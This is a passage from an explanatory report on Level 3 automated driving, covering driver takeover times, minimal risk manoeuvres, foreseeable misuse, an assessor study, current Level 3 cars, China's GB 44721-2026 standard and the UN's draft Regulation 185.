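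In a Virginia Tech review, *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) conclude that ten seconds is often enough for drivers to take over if their other task is mentally undemanding. Earlier studies had suggested about seven seconds. Drivers who are deeply absorbed in something or face a complicated scene may need longer, and the researchers found no universally accepted threshold.

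Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to do in that time. Most people can get their hands on the wheel, which took DEKRA's volunteers about five seconds on average, but full control takes longer. If steering then needs another eight seconds to stabilise, as in Gruden and colleagues' experiments, such a driver would need about thirteen seconds in total.

These results are less worrying than they look if the driver waits before taking over, because the car is still driving and the driver loses nothing by spending eight of the ten seconds looking around. They matter more if an alarm and a blank screen prompt the driver to take over after two seconds.

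There is much less evidence on sleep, because people in experiments can close their eyes without sleeping, and most laboratory drives were too short for anyone to become very sleepy. People who wake suddenly can be groggy for several minutes (sleep inertia), and neither ten nor 25 seconds would be long enough for that to pass. The availability check protects a sleeping driver better than the ten-second wait does, because it can trigger a warning before the driver has to take over.

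### If nobody takes over

Supporters of Level 3 have a strong reply to all these doubts, which is that the car stops by itself if the driver is asleep, absorbed in a film or too slow to take over. They argue that an unready driver therefore causes delay rather than danger, so an imperfect availability check does not matter much.

A minimal risk manoeuvre works well for a driver who does nothing, but less well for one who responds badly. It ends as soon as the driver switches the system off, so a driver who wakes confused, seizes the wheel and brakes can cancel the protection when it is most needed.

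Stopping also carries risks. The car must stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, but a system limited to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes and may stop in its current lane. Both of the 2024 Ford crashes involved vehicles stopped in a motorway lane. The danger is smaller in a traffic jam because following drivers are also moving slowly and the hazard lights are on. On a fast road without a free shoulder, even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in traffic.

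The manoeuvre also depends on working equipment. Under the United Nations text, a system that has had a severe failure may no longer meet the regulation's requirements, and is required only to aim for a safe handover. The driver's condition matters most then, because the car may have no good option except to hand over control.

Nobody can yet say how often these situations occur, and Hua and colleagues found that little is known about how safe Level 3 systems are in real use. Regulation 157 requires each car to record every takeover request, the reason for it (such as an unavailable driver, an empty seat or an unfastened belt) and every minimal risk manoeuvre. If manufacturers shared these records, researchers could count how often drivers fail the checks and how often they leave the car to stop by itself. The required entries would not show how well anyone drove afterwards.

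### Misuse that manufacturers can foresee

Some drivers will not do what a Level 3 system requires. Hua and colleagues found studies that documented people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence. They attribute misuse partly to too much trust in the system and partly to confusion about what it can do or whether it is on.

Regulation 157 makes manufacturers guard against misuse that they can reasonably foresee, as well as against tampering. During approval, they have to explain how they chose their criteria for availability. The required checks deal with these three kinds of misuse very unevenly:

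| Misuse | What the minimum checks would do |
|---|---|
| Leaving the seat | Trigger a takeover request after one second |
| Sleeping | Trigger a warning within about 30 seconds of the last signs of availability |
| Driving drunk | Possibly nothing |

A drunk driver blinks, moves and can look at the road, so they could pass as both available and attentive. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera system classified a drunk driver as attentive. A drunk driver may also respond quickly to the takeover request. A manufacturer could add a check for impairment, but the regulation's examples do not include one.

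Another gap is that the car cannot control a driver's phone or book. When it issues a takeover request, it must switch off films, games and anything else unrelated to driving, but only on its own screens. The experts whom Gerber and colleagues interviewed wanted to limit drivers to the car's own entertainment system, which would close this gap if drivers complied.

### How eight driving assessors behaved

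Eight professional driving assessors held themselves to a higher standard than Regulation 157 sets. The instructions in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' Wizard-of-Oz car allowed them to take their hands off the wheel, feet off the pedals and eyes off the road, as long as they were ready to take over when the system prompted them. One briefly checked his phone, but with few exceptions they kept watching the traffic.

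The language model Gemini 3 Pro Preview sorted the assessors' transcribed comments into five themes. When the car issued a takeover request, the assessors checked their mirrors and looked for space around the car. They wanted to know the reason for the request. They also took over without a request when the car was holding up other traffic, supervised it throughout, and checked which mode it was in. Other language models produced similar themes, but no human analyst independently analysed the transcripts for comparison.

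One assessor could see nothing wrong and wondered whether a motorcyclist had triggered the takeover request. Another looked for a cause and asked himself what he was doing wrong. A driver who does not know the cause cannot tell whether to look for a hazard or just carry on driving. Regulation 157 requires the request to include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, but not an explanation.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that a driving test for Level 3 should check whether candidates:

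- look all around the car before steering or braking;
- search for the reason for the request;
- take over voluntarily when the car disrupts the traffic;
- confirm that the car has changed mode.

A Dutch driving test covers far more than a single look at a mirror, but it lasts only about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone will still be alert after an hour of automated driving.

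The study is better evidence of what experts think drivers should do than of what drivers will do. The assessors averaged 73 minutes in the main part of the experiment and received a takeover request roughly every seven minutes, with some triggered at random by the experimenters. The frequent requests gave the assessors a good reason to keep watching, and so did thinking aloud. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often.

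### Which Level 3 cars exist

When Hua and colleagues submitted their review in August 2025, three companies had put Level 3 systems on the market. China has since approved two cars for trials.

| System | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Sensing Elite | Japan | Launched in 2021 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, California and Nevada | Launched in 2022 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | Launched in 2024 |
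| Arcfox Alpha S (L3 version) | Beijing | Conditionally approved in 2025, for trials |
| Changan's Level 3 car | Chongqing | Conditionally approved in 2025, for trials |

The Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems differ in where they work, how their warnings escalate and how they monitor the driver, according to Hua and colleagues. Regulation 157 allows these differences because it sets minimum requirements and lets each manufacturer choose what evidence to use that the driver is available. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both use turquoise light on the steering wheel. In the United States, which has no federal rules for these systems, Mercedes-Benz needed approval from individual states. Its American version works in heavy motorway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

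Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have recently paused Level 3, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the few situations in which it works. Some described the pause as temporary, and plan either to bring Level 3 back or to go straight to Level 4, where the car does not rely on a person to take over. A buyer in December 2026 therefore could not count on finding all three launched systems on sale.

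Huanqiu reported that the Chinese cars began as trial vehicles that the public could not buy, although people could book a ride. The Arcfox may drive itself at up to 80 km/h in a single lane on certain motorways and urban expressways. The Changan is limited to 50 km/h in congested traffic. Drivers may look away from the road, but must not close their eyes for long, unbuckle the belt or leave the seat. If the car detects any of these actions, it issues a takeover request. These conditions are close to those in Regulation 157, but Huanqiu did not specify how long drivers may close their eyes.

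### China's mandatory standard

China approved its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and its industry ministry announced it on 4 August. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027 but does not cover automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

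The main requirement for drivers is in the headline of a newspaper report by 蔺 (2026), *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (roughly, "Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over"). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European industry, describes the same duty as monitoring the driver's readiness to resume control. Neither account specifies which signs the car must look for, how many it needs or how quickly it must react. Whether the standard is stricter than Regulation 157 depends on those details, because "ability to take over" could mean little more than an occupied seat and open eyes, or it could cover drowsiness and alcohol impairment.

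The standard sets a clearer benchmark for the car, which must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. It also specifies when the car must reduce risk by itself. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that, under the February draft, a Level 3 car whose driver ignored a takeover request could move out of the way of traffic and stop. This would avoid the main danger of stopping in a lane.

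Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file, and an independent laboratory will then test the car in simulation, on a track and on the road. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the user's role in the manual and through other channels, such as their websites and the car's screens. These explanations may not achieve much, since drivers in the Swedish track study had clear instructions and many still expected the car to act.

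Ji Xuehong, a car-industry researcher quoted by 蔺, expects Level 3 to reach large-scale use in China between late 2026 and 2027. If he is right, many drivers may start using these systems before or soon after the standard takes effect.

### The UN's broader regulation

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems. In June 2026, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including cars without a driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations received the text on 28 July as draft Regulation 185. Under its treaty notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months. It was not yet in force in December.

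The new regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the UN working group on automated driving, explained this in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach could suit driver availability, which is difficult to reduce to two signs in 30 seconds. A manufacturer could show that drivers who pass its checks take over safely. But a weak argument is harder to spot than a missed time limit, so the result would depend heavily on who examines the argument.

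The text still includes a fallback user whose availability the car assesses. It also mentions the user's gaze towards the area relevant to the driving task, in a passage that was corrected in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the duty to give users clear guidance. It adds that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that the fallback user's role should be the same under every set of rules.

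Regulators are debating what should happen when an unavailable user tries to take over. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC asked for a clarification in October 2026. For certain systems, the car would start handing over control at the user's request only if it could assess the user as available to drive. If a user woke up confused and pressed the off switch, the car might therefore keep driving.

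This proposal would address the greatest weakness of the minimal risk manoeuvre, which is that an unready driver can cancel it. It would also remove the driver's freedom under Regulation 157 to override a lane-keeping system at any time. If the camera wrongly classed an alert driver as unavailable, the driver could be unable to switch off the system when it was making a mistake. Accurate driver monitoring would therefore matter more than it does now, when a false reading usually leads to a warning or an unnecessary stop.
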